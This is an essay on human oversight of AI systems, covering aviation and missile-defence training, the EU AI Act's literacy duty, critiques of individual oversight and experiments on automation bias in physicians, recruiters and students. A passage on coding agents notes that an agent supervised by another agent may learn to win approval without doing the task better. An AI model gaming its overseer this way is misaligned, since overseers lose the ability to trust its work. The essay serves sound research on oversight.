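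It is also hard to tell how much of aviation's safety record comes from licensing. Kahn and colleagues credit automation with making flying safer overall, and aircraft and procedures improved over the same decades. Professional pilots still made commission errors in the simulator studies of automation bias. Training can also only cover what the manufacturer tells pilots. Boeing added software called MCAS to its 737 Max to help keep the aircraft stable, but did not explain the change well to pilots. Two of these aircraft crashed in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people. American investigators later found that the pilots on those flights, and on a third that narrowly avoided crashing, did not respond as Boeing had assumed they would.

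Overseers of AI agents could face this problem more often than pilots, because a provider can replace the model behind an agent from one week to the next. An annual check would be of little use to an administrator whose agent changed last week, so a qualification for overseeing agents would have to lapse when the system changes significantly.

### The same automation in two armed services

Kahn and colleagues also compare two similar American missile defence systems, the Army's Patriot and the Navy's AEGIS. Both track incoming aircraft and missiles by radar and guide missiles to intercept them. Operators can identify each object themselves or leave that to the system. They can also let the system choose targets while they decide whether to fire, or let it fire on its own unless someone halts it. That last setting makes these weapons more like AI agents than the decision aids in most experiments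 are, although their task is much narrower than an agent's.

The US Army relied heavily on the automation in its Patriot missile system. Its 2002 guidance made automatic firing the default, because operators have very little time to decide about a ballistic missile. Critics said that its training consisted of rote drills, with little practice in judgement. Patriot also had a reputation for success from the 1991 Gulf War. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, the system was involved in three friendly fire incidents. In two of them it misclassified coalition aircraft, and three people died. In some of the incidents Patriot was not firing automatically, and an operator with the authority to refuse made a commission error by confirming the attack on a wrongly identified target.

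The Navy gave people a larger role. Several qualified sailors help identify each aircraft, and they can do this by hand even when AEGIS is running autonomously. A 1991 training manual warned that the equipment for recognising friendly aircraft might be malfunctioning. If an aircraft gave no friendly reply, the crew should send other aircraft to look at it, but if time was short they had to assume it was an enemy. The manual therefore taught crews a specific way the system could fail and how to check for it, and the Navy supplied enough people to carry out the check. The Navy also described training as a process that never ends.

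This comparison supports the view that organisations can influence how much operators rely on a machine. Kahn and colleagues quote a researcher who argued that a semi-automatic system is in effect fully automatic if its staff are inadequately trained.

The Navy's approach did not prevent a worse disaster. In 1988 the USS Vincennes, one of the first ships with AEGIS, shot down an Iranian airliner and killed nearly 300 people. AEGIS had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian and climbing, but the crew, who were fighting Iranian ships and had warnings of an attack, reported it as military and descending. Kahn and colleagues treat this as a bias against automation. Overseers who have learned only to distrust a system will sometimes reject correct information from it, so they also need to know when to believe it.

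The two systems' records do not show that the Navy's crews made fewer mistakes. Kahn and colleagues do not report how many objects each service's operators identified, or how many of their system's errors they caught. The Army and the Navy differed in doctrine and staffing as well as training. A 2005 official review of Patriot blamed a series of human and technical failures, including unsuitable displays and software. The Navy's manual appeared three years after the Vincennes incident, so it is not evidence of what that crew had learned.

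### What an AI literacy duty leaves out

Aviation's rules contain three things that Article 4 lacks:

- A tested standard. An examiner watches the pilot deal with a failure and decides whether the response was good enough. Under Article 4, the shop can record that its administrator attended a course without anyone finding out whether they would notice that 1,312 deletions are too many for 900 duplicates.
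- Repeated practice. Pilots rehearse rare failures throughout their careers. Article 4 sets no interval for training and does not require practice on the system that the person actually oversees.
- The power to withdraw a licence. A pilot who no longer meets the standard has to stop flying. An administrator who approves one bad deletion after another can keep the job of approving them, as far as Article 4 is concerned.

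Article 26(2) comes closer, because it makes competence a condition of the job, but there is still no licence to take away.

A licence would also fix the main weakness of the demand argument. An airline does not have to judge for itself whether an applicant can fly, because an examiner has already tested them, and it cannot save money by hiring someone who failed. Employers of AI overseers have no such test. Kahn and colleagues suggest that organisations and governments may need to create qualification and requalification regimes suited to each technology and its use.

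### Why the EU went the other way

The EU has instead weakened its literacy duty. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed removing the duty from companies. William Fry's *EU Digital Omnibus Proposal Key AI Proposals* (2025), a law firm's comparison of the texts, quotes the proposed wording, under which the Commission and the member states would "encourage" organisations to ensure sufficient literacy.

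The European Data Protection Board and the European Data Protection Supervisor, which oversee the application of EU data protection law, objected. In a press release on their joint opinion, EDPB and EDPS (2026) recommended keeping the AI literacy duty on providers and deployers, and said any new duty for public bodies should complement it. According to Reed Smith's *EDPB EDPS issue joint opinion on the EU Digital Omnibus on AI*, they argued that AI literacy raises ethical and social awareness and helps people protect fundamental rights. The final law was a compromise that left organisations with a weaker duty.

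The European Union cited cost and the variety of organisations that the duty covers. A bakery that uses a chatbot to write advertisements is a deployer under the Act, and so is a bank that uses AI to score loan applicants. A level of literacy sufficient for the bakery would be far too low for the bank. If every deployer had to give its staff something like a pilot's training, the bakery would spend more on training than its chatbot's mistakes could cost. Organisations also differ in experience with AI. Velasco and colleagues cite 2025 figures showing that 42 percent of enterprises in Denmark used AI, compared with 5.2 percent in Romania.

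An employer can pay for a course and give people time to attend, but it can't make each of them learn. The new version allows for this, which arguably also makes it fairer. AI Campus' *EU AI Act* (2026), a notice from a German provider of free courses, welcomed the change as pragmatic.

These are good reasons not to hold everybody to one standard, but weaker reasons to have no standard at all. Aviation rules require less of a private pilot than of an airline captain, but both must pass tests. Article 4 is an obligation of means, so a company can comply just as well with a poor course as with a good one, and usually for less money. Nobody has to check which staff can recognise an error. The old version of Article 4 had much the same weakness.

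A defender of the amendment could reply that a stricter duty would have been unenforceable because no suitable test exists. Velasco and colleagues provide some support for this. They cite a 2024 review which found that researchers had designed the validated AI literacy tests for students and the general population, and had checked few of them beyond basic validity. They also state that no published evidence shows that any AI literacy programme does what Article 4 calls for. If so, an authority could not have reliably determined whether a company had reached a required level.

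### A proposal for training by role

The web edition of Interface's *An operational framework for AI literacy in the workplace* (2026) accounts for the amendment and proposes three levels of literacy. A person's level depends on how they work with AI, regardless of seniority or technical background, and each level includes the ones below it.

| Level | Who belongs to it | What they should know | What the employer documents |
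|---|---|---|---|
| L0, baseline | Relevant staff, contractors and service providers | What AI is, which systems the organisation uses, common risks, and where to report problems | Awareness training or an equivalent measure |
| L1, operational | People whose role requires them to use AI | How their systems fail, how to verify outputs, when to escalate, and the relevant legal duties | Training on the specific system, and the reasons for matching it to roles and risks |
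| L2, oversight | People who operate or oversee high-risk systems | How to monitor the system, recognise malfunctions and bias, and decide when and how to intervene | An assessment of the person's competence and their assignment to oversight, reviewed every year or when the system changes |

The PDF edition sets out five steps. The organisation lists its AI systems and the people who interact with them, assigns each person to a level, trains them to that level, records what it did and why, and reviews the result whenever systems or roles change, and at least once a year for L2.

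L2 would supply part of what Article 4 leaves out. It calls for repeated assessments of the overseer, and it addresses the problem of the 737 Max by calling for reassessment when the system changes. But the employer carries out the assessments, and the framework sets no pass mark and does not specify what happens to an overseer who does badly.

The framework also places some overseers of agents too low. The shop's customer database is not a high-risk system, so the administrator who approves deletions would be at L1. They would get training on the agent, but the shop would not have to assess whether they can catch its mistakes, even when the agent is about to delete records that nobody can restore. Interface bases the levels on the nature and consequences of a person's work with AI, so the shop could reasonably choose to apply L2 to the administrator.

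Interface recommends waiting to issue certificates until researchers have developed a valid measure of what people learn. Otherwise, it warns, certification could become a box-ticking exercise that encourages untested courses. The United Kingdom already offers free short courses that meet a government benchmark through its AI Skills Hub, and people who complete them earn a digital badge to show employers. The programme aims to train 10 million workers by 2030. The benchmark applies to course content, so an employer who sees the badge knows what the person was taught but not how many of an agent's errors they would catch.

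## The case against relying on the individual overseer

Better courses and stricter exams help only if a well-trained person can oversee an AI system. Some critics doubt this, at least for oversight as most rules describe it. They want institutions to show that a system and its oversight work before anyone uses the system, so that safety no longer depends mainly on the individual overseer.

### Green's argument

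Green (2021) made this case about government algorithms, most of which are decision aids. He surveyed 41 policies that prescribe human oversight and found three approaches. Twenty restrict decisions that a machine makes alone, as the GDPR does. Fourteen emphasise that officials may depart from the algorithm's advice. The other seven require officials to be meaningfully involved, for example by understanding the system and having the power to overrule it.

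Green argues that people cannot do what these oversight policies require. An agency can get around a restriction on fully automated decisions by having someone glance at each case. Discretion protects people only if officials use it to reject wrong recommendations, and the research Green reviews suggests that they often follow bad advice and override good advice. Requiring meaningful involvement is more ambitious, but it relies on aids such as explanations, which have not reliably helped people notice an algorithm's mistakes.

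Green concludes from this that human oversight policies make faulty algorithms look legitimate. Suppose a city wants software to decide who loses housing benefit, and critics object that it makes too many mistakes. The city answers that a caseworker will review every decision. Because this sounds reassuring, nobody makes the city prove that the software is accurate enough, or that a caseworker with 80 files a day would notice its mistakes. Green writes that oversight policies create a false sense of security and let vendors and agencies avoid accountability for harm.

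He proposes institutional oversight in two stages. Before an agency adopts an algorithm, it must justify using one for the decision and have empirical evidence for any form of human oversight it proposes. The public then reviews the justification through a democratic process and can refuse approval. The city would have to find out before launch how many wrong decisions its caseworkers catch. The proposal reverses the burden of proof, because at present critics usually have to show that oversight has failed, after people have already lost their benefits.

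The EU's AI Act does part of this. Article 27 requires some deployers to describe their human oversight in advance, but they need not show that it works, and no authority has to approve it. The Act also requires providers to test high-risk systems before sale, which weakens Green's charge that oversight policies leave the algorithm unexamined. The democratic stage has no obvious equivalent for most companies. A regulator could stand in for the public when a bank wants to score loan applicants, but a hearing is unlikely for an agent that removes duplicate customer records.

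### Twelve assumptions about oversight

The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS) reached a similar conclusion from a wider range of cases. Its *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025) sets out twelve assumptions that the EDPS considers flawed and illustrates each with a real case or a study. The assumptions concern the technology, how people interact with it, and how people behave.

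| Concerns | Assumption | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Technology | The system will meet only the conditions its designers expected | In 2016 a Tesla on Autopilot failed to detect a white truck against a bright sky, and the crash was fatal |
| Technology | The system will hand over to a person in unusual cases | Babylon Health's symptom checker, part of a British health service, missed serious conditions such as heart attacks |
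| Interaction | Automation does not influence human judgement | In a study of 27 radiologists reading 50 mammograms, accuracy fell significantly when the AI's suggestions were wrong |
| Interaction | A decision is not automated if a person supervises it | Police in Durham, England, frequently followed a tool's predictions about reoffending, although officers had the final say |
| Interaction | Overseers have the authority to decide | An algorithm gave about 40 percent of British students lower exam grades than their teachers had predicted, and an advisory group had no power to change it |
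| Interaction | People and machines work better together | Boeing expected its MCAS software and the pilots to complement each other, and two 737 Max aircraft crashed |
| Interaction | Overseers have workable ways to override the system | Polish employment advisers could change an algorithm's classification of job seekers, but they had too much work and some managers forbade it |
| Interaction | Explanations improve oversight | In an experiment with 220 clinicians, they chose antidepressants less accurately when wrong advice came with simple explanations |
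| Interaction | Oversight makes up for a system's defects | IBM's Watson for Oncology recommended unsafe treatments, and many doctors lacked the time or knowledge to challenge it |
| Behaviour | Overseers know what to do | Judges and police in the Basque Country often lacked the training to interpret a tool that scores the risk of partner violence |
| Behaviour | Overseers are able to do it | The safety driver of an Uber test car was watching a television show on her phone when it killed a pedestrian in 2018 |
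| Behaviour | Overseers have fitting intentions | Australian officials sent out debt notices from the Robodebt system without proper review, because their targets rewarded volume |

Only some of these are cases of automation bias. The Polish advisers had the authority to override the algorithm, but heavy workloads, unclear guidelines and, in some cases, their own managers made that authority hard to use. More training might have helped them judge the classifications, but it would not have reduced the workload or changed the managers' minds. In theory, the Australian officials had the power and understanding to reject a debt notice, but their targets discouraged careful review. This supports the critics' view that the institution matters more than the skill of the person it appoints. But an institution can change targets and workloads, so these cases do not show that nobody could have done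 the job.

The list also includes only failures, not the errors that overseers in the same offices may have caught. Figures from routine use can be hard to interpret too, because the rate at which overseers agree with a system doesn't show how many of its mistakes they caught. The EDPS cites an audit which found that police officers followed the recommendations of Viogén, a Spanish algorithm that assesses the risk of domestic violence, in 95 percent of cases. The officers may have caught every mistake if Viogén was right 95 percent of the time, but if it was right only 80 percent of the time, they followed at least three quarters of its mistakes.

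The EDPS treats individual overseers as one safeguard among several and devotes much of its document to making their work more effective. It agrees most closely with Green when it warns that organisations may test a system less thoroughly because they expect people to catch its defects.

### An experiment with recruiters and bankers

Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues at the European Commission's Joint Research Centre tested whether overseers prevent discrimination. *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making* describes their online experiment on a decision aid, which they ran in Italy and Germany in 2023.

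First, 528 members of the public acted as applicants. They added up as many sets of numbers as they could in five minutes, then received a loan and chose how much to pay back. The researchers used the results to train models that predicted who would make a good employee or borrower. The "generic" models took gender and nationality into account, and the "fair" ones did not.

Then 1,411 professionals in human resources and banking each chose one applicant from each of twelve pairs. About a third had no AI, a third had a fair model and a third had a generic one. Those with a model could see how it graded each characteristic, including any credit it gave for being a man. The researchers had also told those with the generic model that relying on it might lead them to discriminate.

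The professionals followed the generic model as readily as the fair one. Without AI, they favoured women. They no longer did so when using the fair model, and they discriminated against women when using the generic one. The generic model also biased their choices against Italian applicants, while the fair model did not reduce bias by nationality.

Yet Gaudeul and colleagues did not find automation bias, and they describe their participants as averse to algorithms. Even when the model graded one applicant two points above the other, participants chose the higher-graded applicant only about 55 percent of the time. Most would have earned significantly more by always following the model, whichever model they had.

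This is a problem for a law that singles out automation bias. If anything, these people trusted the machine too little. They rejected much of its advice but did not selectively reject the discriminatory advice, so some of it still got through.

The experiment is a limited test of oversight because the professionals were paid according to how well their chosen applicants performed and were not told to prevent discrimination. The generic models were also more accurate on the researchers' data, at about 92 percent compared with 85 percent for the fair ones, so ignoring gender and nationality could cost participants money. The results show that people do not reliably filter out discrimination on their own initiative, but not that people assigned and paid to do so would fail.

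But most recruiters work under similar incentives. In follow-up interviews and workshops with 13 of the professionals, participants put their company's interests ahead of their own view of fairness and asked for clearer guidance on when to override the AI. EU Policy Lab's *Understanding the impact of Human-AI interaction on discrimination* (2025), the research centre's own summary, concludes that Europe should move from individual oversight to an integrated system that addresses both human and AI biases. The gender results give this some support, since removing gender and nationality from the model changed whom the professionals chose, while warning them about the generic model did not prevent discrimination.

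### When a person adds something to a machine

Critics also cite experiments that compare people, AI systems and the two together. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone combined many of these in a 2024 meta-analysis, which Gaube and colleagues cite as evidence that overseers can fail to detect errors or to intervene effectively. On average, people working with AI did worse than either the people or the AI alone, whichever was better, though they did better than people without AI. The combination tended to help where people were better at the task than the AI, and to hurt where the AI was better.

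For oversight, the relevant comparison is between a person and a system together and the system alone. The meta-analysis suggests that adding a person to a system that already outperforms them will often make the results worse, and this will apply to more tasks as systems improve. But its experiments predate current agents, and average performance is not quite the right measure of an overseer. An administrator could reject a dozen harmless deletions and catch one that would have wiped out the shop's customer database, lowering average performance but preventing serious harm. Gaube and colleagues accordingly define effective oversight by how far it reduces the likelihood and severity of harm.

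### Do officials really defer to algorithms?

One reply to Green is that people may not defer to machines as much as he suggests. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc (2023) tested for automation bias in three experiments in the Netherlands, one of them with civil servants. They found no evidence that people followed an algorithm's advice more than the same advice from a human expert.

They also tested for what they call selective adherence, following advice more readily when it fits a stereotype. They found it among members of the public, for both kinds of adviser, but not among the civil servants, whom they tested shortly after a Dutch scandal over an algorithm that discriminated in childcare benefits. The scandal may have made the officials more alert to discrimination.

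These results count against the idea that people are especially deferential to machines, but we can learn less from them about whether people can oversee one. In this design, someone who accepts every recommendation from both the algorithm and the expert shows no automation bias, because they treat the two alike. But the shop's administrator may trust the agent exactly as much as a colleague and still show automation bias by approving 1,312 deletions without opening the log.

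Gaudeul and colleagues group this work with other research showing that people rely on AI more when it supports what they already believe. Such overseers pose a different problem, because a recruiter who shares an AI hiring agent's biases will overrule it mainly when it is right.

### Is imperfect review better than none?

An overseer who catches half of a system's errors still prevents some harm. Green acknowledges a case where review worked fairly well. In Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, staff who use an algorithm's risk scores to screen reports of child abuse and neglect overrode many of its errors. He also rejects removing human oversight and leaving the algorithm to decide.

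A simple calculation shows when imperfect review is worthwhile. Let *p* be the share of an agent's actions that are harmful, *c* the overseer's catch rate, and *f* the share of good actions that the overseer wrongly stops. Let *H* be the cost of a harmful action, *W* the cost of stopping a good one, and *R* the cost of a single review. Review pays for itself if

*c* × *p* × *H* > *f* × (1 − *p*) × *W* + *R*.

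Suppose the shop's agent proposes 1,000 deletions, of which ten are harmful. The administrator catches five of the harmful ones and wrongly stops 20 good ones. Each review costs €1 and each wrongly stopped deletion €10, so oversight costs €1,200. If a harmful deletion costs the shop €1,000, the administrator saves it €5,000, far more than the oversight costs. If a harmful deletion costs only €100, the saving is €500, and the shop would do better without the review. Weak oversight can therefore be valuable when a few errors are very costly, provided the overseer notices some of them.

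Green's argument about legitimacy still applies, because the calculation assumes that the error rate stays the same whether or not anyone reviews the agent. Suppose the shop would let an agent run unattended only if at most 1 percent of its deletions were harmful. Because the administrator reviews everything, the shop settles for a cheaper agent with a rate of 3 percent. The administrator catches half of the harmful deletions, as the shop hoped, but the other half still make up 1.5 percent of the agent's deletions. The shop's customers are therefore worse off than if it had not relied on the review.

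Imperfect human review is better than none if the organisation would have used the same system anyway, but it may do harm if the organisation accepts a worse system because someone will review its output. Green gives reasons to expect that organisations will do this, but his survey covers the content of policies and cannot show how often organisations actually lower their standards.

There is also a reason to keep people involved besides catching errors. *Better together*, an article on human oversight in the AI Act, links oversight to correcting bias and to fairness, meaning accountability and empathy. Someone who has lost their housing benefit may want a person to listen to their circumstances and answer for the decision. A caseworker can do this even if they rarely find an error in the software. But this takes time with the claimant, which a caseworker who approves files all day does not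 have.

### Institutions can fail in the same way

Oversight still requires competence when responsibility moves to an institution. Somebody in the city has to judge whether the evidence for the benefit software is sound, and a committee can approve a weak study as carelessly as a caseworker approves a file. The British exam case is an example. The regulator's external advisory group had no power to change how the regulator applied the algorithm. The Royal Statistical Society offered to help review it but met with non-disclosure agreements and limited engagement.

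Johann Laux, whose proposal the EDPS summarises, would design oversight around distrust of the overseers. Organisations would have to justify using a system and publish the results of tests of their human oversight. Overseers would serve limited terms or rotate, so that they do not grow too close to the provider, and would decide in groups within narrow mandates. People could challenge the outcome in court. The EDPS notes that deciding in groups can reduce individual biases but does not guarantee greater competence.

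Institutions have one clear advantage in that they can see many decisions at once. Lumbroso (2026), in *Cybernetic and Epistemic*, discusses a study of felony sentencing in Virginia. Judges there received risk scores for defendants but could depart from them, and they used this discretion differently by race even when the scores were identical. Nobody could have seen this by reading a single judgment, but an econometric study later found it in the aggregate data.

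Gaube and colleagues build this division of labour into a framework with three layers. Some people watch individual outputs and can stop them in real time. Others, such as developers, study the system's behaviour over days or weeks and retrain or redesign it. Compliance officers enforce laws and contracts. In the shop, the administrator would still approve deletions, but someone else would compare a month of approvals with the records that customers later reported missing. The two jobs call for different skills, and neither replaces the other; the monthly comparison, for example, cannot restore a record that the agent deleted this morning.

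### What follows for using a system

The critics' evidence supports a moderate conclusion and a stronger one. The moderate conclusion is that nobody should count human oversight as a safeguard until someone has shown that it works for the system and setting in question. Walter (2023), in a policy brief on the draft AI Act, similarly argues that organisations should rely on human monitors only where there is proof that they prevent harm in the given case. He cites an online experiment by Biermann and others in which participants could not identify and improve an algorithm's wrong recommendations.

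Under the moderate conclusion, the shop can keep its administrator, but it must judge the agent as if nobody were watching until it knows how many bad deletions the administrator catches. The evidence supports this modest demand well. Results vary so much between the Allegheny staff, the recruiters and the officials behind Robodebt that there is no good reason to base a policy on the assumption that oversight will succeed.

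The strong conclusion, that nobody should deploy a system where oversight cannot work, needs two further premises. The first is that the system is too dangerous to run unattended. People may be unable to review a spam filter effectively, because no one could read all the mail, but its mistakes are tolerable and people can look in the spam folder. The second is that the alternative is better. If the city gives up its benefit software, caseworkers will decide alone, and they have biases too. The professionals in the Joint Research Centre's experiment favoured women and Germans before any AI advised them.

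It is also hard to show that oversight cannot work, rather than that it has not worked so far. The best argument that it cannot work in principle comes from Lisanne Bainbridge's 1983 paper *Ironies of Automation*, which the EDPS quotes. Engineers automate a task because the computer does it better than the operator, then ask the operator to make sure the computer does it properly. Bainbridge concluded that the operator cannot check in real time whether the computer is following its rules correctly, and can only judge whether its decisions seem acceptable.

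This argument is most convincing when checking an answer is as hard as producing it, as when an agent weighs hundreds of facts about a loan applicant. It is less convincing when there is a quick way to check. The administrator could never compare every customer record by hand, but anyone can see that 1,312 is more than 900. Whether oversight is possible therefore depends partly on what evidence the system shows the overseer, which designers can change.

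Agents make the strong conclusion more plausible for some tasks. Lumbroso observes that several coding agents still ask people to approve commands that those people cannot realistically assess in the time available. He points out that when a check requires only approval or rejection, a person can complete it without understanding anything about the agent's output. Adding a second agent as supervisor does not necessarily help, because an agent that learns what its supervisor accepts may get better at winning approval without getting better at the task. If a command that people cannot assess could also do irreversible damage, the company should at least deny the agent permission to run it.

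Agents also make it harder to meet the moderate standard. Green's first stage requires evidence before adoption, which suits an algorithm that an agency buys once and uses for years. If the provider replaced the agent's model, the catch rate that the shop had measured for its administrator might no longer apply.

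## Does training reduce automation bias?

Whether training helps overseers catch more errors depends on what it teaches. In experiments, people followed fewer wrong recommendations after being told about automation bias, and they noticed more missing alerts after practising with an aid that sometimes failed to give one. Neither kind of training helped with every kind of error, and there is much less evidence that general lessons about AI help at all. These experiments used decision aids, so they are only indirect evidence about AI agents.

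### Trained physicians and a chatbot with planted errors

The most direct test of people with AI literacy training is a randomised trial run in Pakistan from June to August 2025, which Qazi and colleagues report in *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*. All 44 physicians in the trial had completed 20 hours of training on large language models (LLMs), the AI systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. The training covered what LLMs can do, how to write prompts for them and how to evaluate their output critically.

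Each physician had 75 minutes to diagnose six fictitious patients. They could consult ChatGPT's diagnoses alongside conventional reference sources, but did not have to. Half of the physicians had access to error-free advice, while the other half had access to advice in which the researchers had planted errors in three of the six cases. Three graders scored the diagnoses each physician considered, the evidence for and against them, and the proposed next steps, without knowing which advice the physician had received.

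Physicians with error-free advice scored 84.9 percent on average, and those with flawed advice scored 73.3 percent. After statistical adjustment the gap was 14.0 points, with an uncertainty range of 8.3 to 19.7. Flawed advice also made physicians less likely to put the right diagnosis first (76.1 percent of cases, compared with 90.5 percent with error-free advice). NEJM Clinician, which summarises medical research, reports that about 70 percent of participants in both groups consulted ChatGPT. Some physicians assigned to flawed advice therefore never saw it, so the errors probably did more harm to those who did than the average suggests.

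The trial shows that wrong advice can still mislead physicians who are free to ignore it, even after 20 hours of AI literacy training. It cannot show whether the training helped, because both groups had taken it. FindATrial's *Measuring automation bias in doctors using AI for diagnosis*, a copy of the trial's registration, lists at least 10 hours of LLM training as a condition for taking part. Without the training, the 14-point gap might have been larger or the same.

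The 14 points are not a clean measure of automation bias either, because one group had correct advice on six cases and the other on only three. A physician in the second group who spotted every planted error and worked those cases out alone would show no automation bias, but could still score lower than a colleague who had correct advice on all six. To separate the harm of bad advice from the loss of good advice, the trial would have needed a third group without a chatbot, like the students who flew without an aid in Skitka's first experiment.

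### A trial of access to a language model

An earlier trial from the same research programme found that good advice can make a large difference. *The impact of large language models on diagnostic reasoning among LLM-trained physicians* reports on 60 licensed physicians in Pakistan who took part between December 2024 and May 2025. The physicians had trained in AI, including LLMs. The researchers then randomly assigned them to use conventional resources either alone or with an LLM.

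Among the 58 physicians who finished, those with the LLM scored 71.4 percent per case and those without it scored 42.6 percent, an adjusted difference of 27.5 points. Both groups took about ten minutes per case, so the LLM saved no measurable time.

The researchers conclude in the trial's abstract that the result underscores a critical need for AI education. But they varied access to the LLM, not education, so physicians with no training might have gained just as much from using the LLM.

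*Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (Goh, Gallo and colleagues, 2024), an earlier trial, found that access to an LLM gave no significant gain to physicians who had no special training in prompting. Training may explain why the physicians in Pakistan gained so much, but the two trials recruited different physicians at different times, and those in Pakistan may have had more room to improve. Only random assignment to training could rule out such explanations.

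The LLM working alone scored 11.5 points higher than the trained physicians who used it, so they did not get the full benefit of its good advice. The physicians in the later trial did worse when the advice was bad. Both results would occur if physicians could not reliably tell good advice from bad. Neither trial shows whether a longer or different course would have given them that ability. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* (Qazi, Ali and colleagues, 2026), the programme's latest trial, tested warning cues rather than training, so it does not show this either.

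"Training" can mean teaching facts about AI, building skill at the task, warning people about automation bias, or letting them practise with a system that fails. The physicians' course mostly taught facts about LLMs and how to use them. The other kinds of training could have different effects, so a result for one kind is weak evidence about the others.

### Facts about AI

Knowing a little about AI may make people rely on it more. *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2024) describes a survey experiment with 9,000 adults in nine countries. Participants judged whether aircraft in pictures belonged to their own country's military or an adversary's. They then usually received a suggestion from an AI system or a human analyst, and could change their answer.

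Horowitz and Kahn found that people with the least AI background were slightly averse to the algorithm. Those with a little more relied on it too much, and this tendency levelled off among people with the most. They attribute this to a version of the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which people with a superficial knowledge of a subject overestimate how well they understand it. On this account, an hour's introduction to AI could be worse than no training for someone who would otherwise have been wary. Employees who have just learned what a neural network is may feel able to judge a model's output without knowing how it tends to go wrong.

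But the survey compared people who already differed in background; it did not train anyone. Those differences may be correlated with others, such as age or enthusiasm for technology. *What is Human in Judgment?*, a follow-up by Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), also reports that knowledge made up only one fifth of the original background index. The rest was experience with AI and familiarity with it, such as having read about it in the news. Only 25 of the 9,000 people answered both questions in the knowledge quiz correctly. The curve therefore provides a lot of evidence about people who have heard of AI or used it, but very little about people who have studied it.

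Other evidence suggests that confidence can grow faster than knowledge. Rutgers University's *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don't Want It in Charge* describes an online survey of 5,154 American adults in July 2026. Among people who used AI every day, 82 percent said they understood the basics of how it works, compared with 59 percent of all respondents. But when asked whether 12 statements about AI were accurate, daily users got 49 percent right and the whole sample got 48 percent. An employer who chooses the office's heaviest chatbot user to oversee an agent could therefore be selecting for confidence rather than knowledge.

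A quiz after a course would at least reveal such a gap, but an overseer can learn that models make mistakes, pass the quiz and still accept the next wrong answer. In *Exploring the Effects of Machine Learning Literacy Interventions on Laypeople's Reliance*, Chiang and Yin (2022) examined a more useful outcome, whether lessons change how much people rely on a model.

Medical teachers have tried combining facts about AI with practice in applying them. In *Diagnostic reasoning with and without AI*, Hayden, Blanco and colleagues (2026) gave second-year medical students a lecture on what AI can and cannot do, then had them rank possible diagnoses for a patient, consult a chatbot and rank the diagnoses again. Of 185 students, 65 became more accurate and 26 less accurate. Both groups rated the AI as more influential than did students whose accuracy stayed the same. Students could apparently tell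 that the chatbot had influenced them without knowing whether it had made them more accurate.

Every student had heard the lecture, so this exercise cannot measure the lecture's effect either. Hayden and colleagues present the lecture, the case practice and a teacher-led discussion as one approach to the problem. Even after the lecture, more than a tenth of the students did worse with the AI than they did alone, although accuracy improved overall.

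### Skill at the task itself

The follow-up to the aircraft survey tested people with much more relevant training. In May 2025, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin gave the same task to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy. They compared the cadets with 702 people from the original survey who were 25 or younger and had attended university. The cadets changed their answers after 14 percent of the suggestions, and the comparison group after 23 percent.

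The cadets also paid more attention to evidence of the adviser's quality. They were nearly twice as likely to change their answer when the adviser had been extensively tested as when testing was still under way. The public barely distinguished between the two. West Point teaches all its cadets about working with AI, and Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin think military education may have made the cadets better judges of when to trust it, though they acknowledge they cannot prove this.

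A simpler explanation is that the cadets were better at recognising aircraft. In the practice rounds, they identified 77 percent correctly, while the public managed 52 percent, about what they would have got by guessing between the two possible answers. People who are guessing have more reason to take advice than people who can see the answer. The cadets were also not assigned to West Point at random, and the groups differed in other ways. The cadets had chosen a military career, more of them had studied science or engineering, and they took the test three years after the public did.

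Poor skill and automation bias can lead to the same missed error. An experiment reported in *Automation bias in electronic prescribing* (Lyell, Magrabi and colleagues, 2017) separates them better. In it, 120 students in the last two years of medical school in Australia prescribed for nine invented patients. Each patient's list included one medicine that was clearly unsafe for that patient, and a drug reference was one click away. The system gave no alerts in some cases and correctly flagged the unsafe medicine in others. In the rest, it missed the unsafe medicine and raised a false alarm about a safe one.

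The students missed the unsafe medicine in 49 percent of cases without alerts, 8 percent with correct alerts, and 78 percent with incorrect ones. The same students worked under all three conditions, so the comparison suggests they would have missed about half of the unsafe medicines anyway and that incorrect alerts added about 29 percentage points. A course that eliminated automation bias could have removed those 29 points. Preventing the remaining errors would have required better knowledge of medicines or more diligence in looking them up.

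The same limit applies to the shop's database administrator. Their database skill determines which wrong deletions they could recognise if they paid full attention, and automation bias makes them notice fewer of those.

It is less clear whether domain skill also reduces the bias. In *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks*, Ziadeh and Knoche (2025) reviewed 37 studies of people using AI to interpret data and make decisions. Studies that divided the work between person and machine in similar ways had conflicting results on whether domain experts showed automation bias. Ziadeh and Knoche attribute contradictions in the field partly to vague task descriptions and too little testing with the people who would do the tasks in real settings. A radiologist has years of practice at reading scans but is a novice at predicting house prices in a laboratory,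 and a study that calls the radiologist an "expert" at both will produce confusing results.

Experts can often judge the raw data without help, which is a clear advantage, but they lose some of it if they read the machine's answer first. Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient* quotes a researcher, Xu, who found that people deferred more to an AI recommendation when they saw it before thinking for themselves. Both physicians and laypeople did this, and physicians deferred particularly strongly when they saw an LLM's explanation first. An administrator who reads "remove confirmed duplicates" before opening the log may start looking for reasons the agent is right.

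### Warnings about automation bias

Explaining automation bias to people can reduce it. The best evidence comes from an experiment in which Skitka varied the instructions for the flight task. The 144 students flew four simulated flights, 48 of them alone and the others in pairs. As before, the aid failed to announce six events and gave six false directives.

The researchers told some students that they could check the aid's directives against the instruments, and others that they must. A third group also had to check every directive, but first heard that people tend to rely too much on automated aids, what omission and commission errors are, and how to avoid them.

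Students who heard about the bias followed an average of 2.59 of the six false directives, or 43 percent. Those told they could check followed 3.84, and those told they must check followed 3.31. The difference between "could" and "must" was not statistically significant. An order to check therefore had little effect on its own, but it worked better when students understood what kind of mistake they were likely to make.

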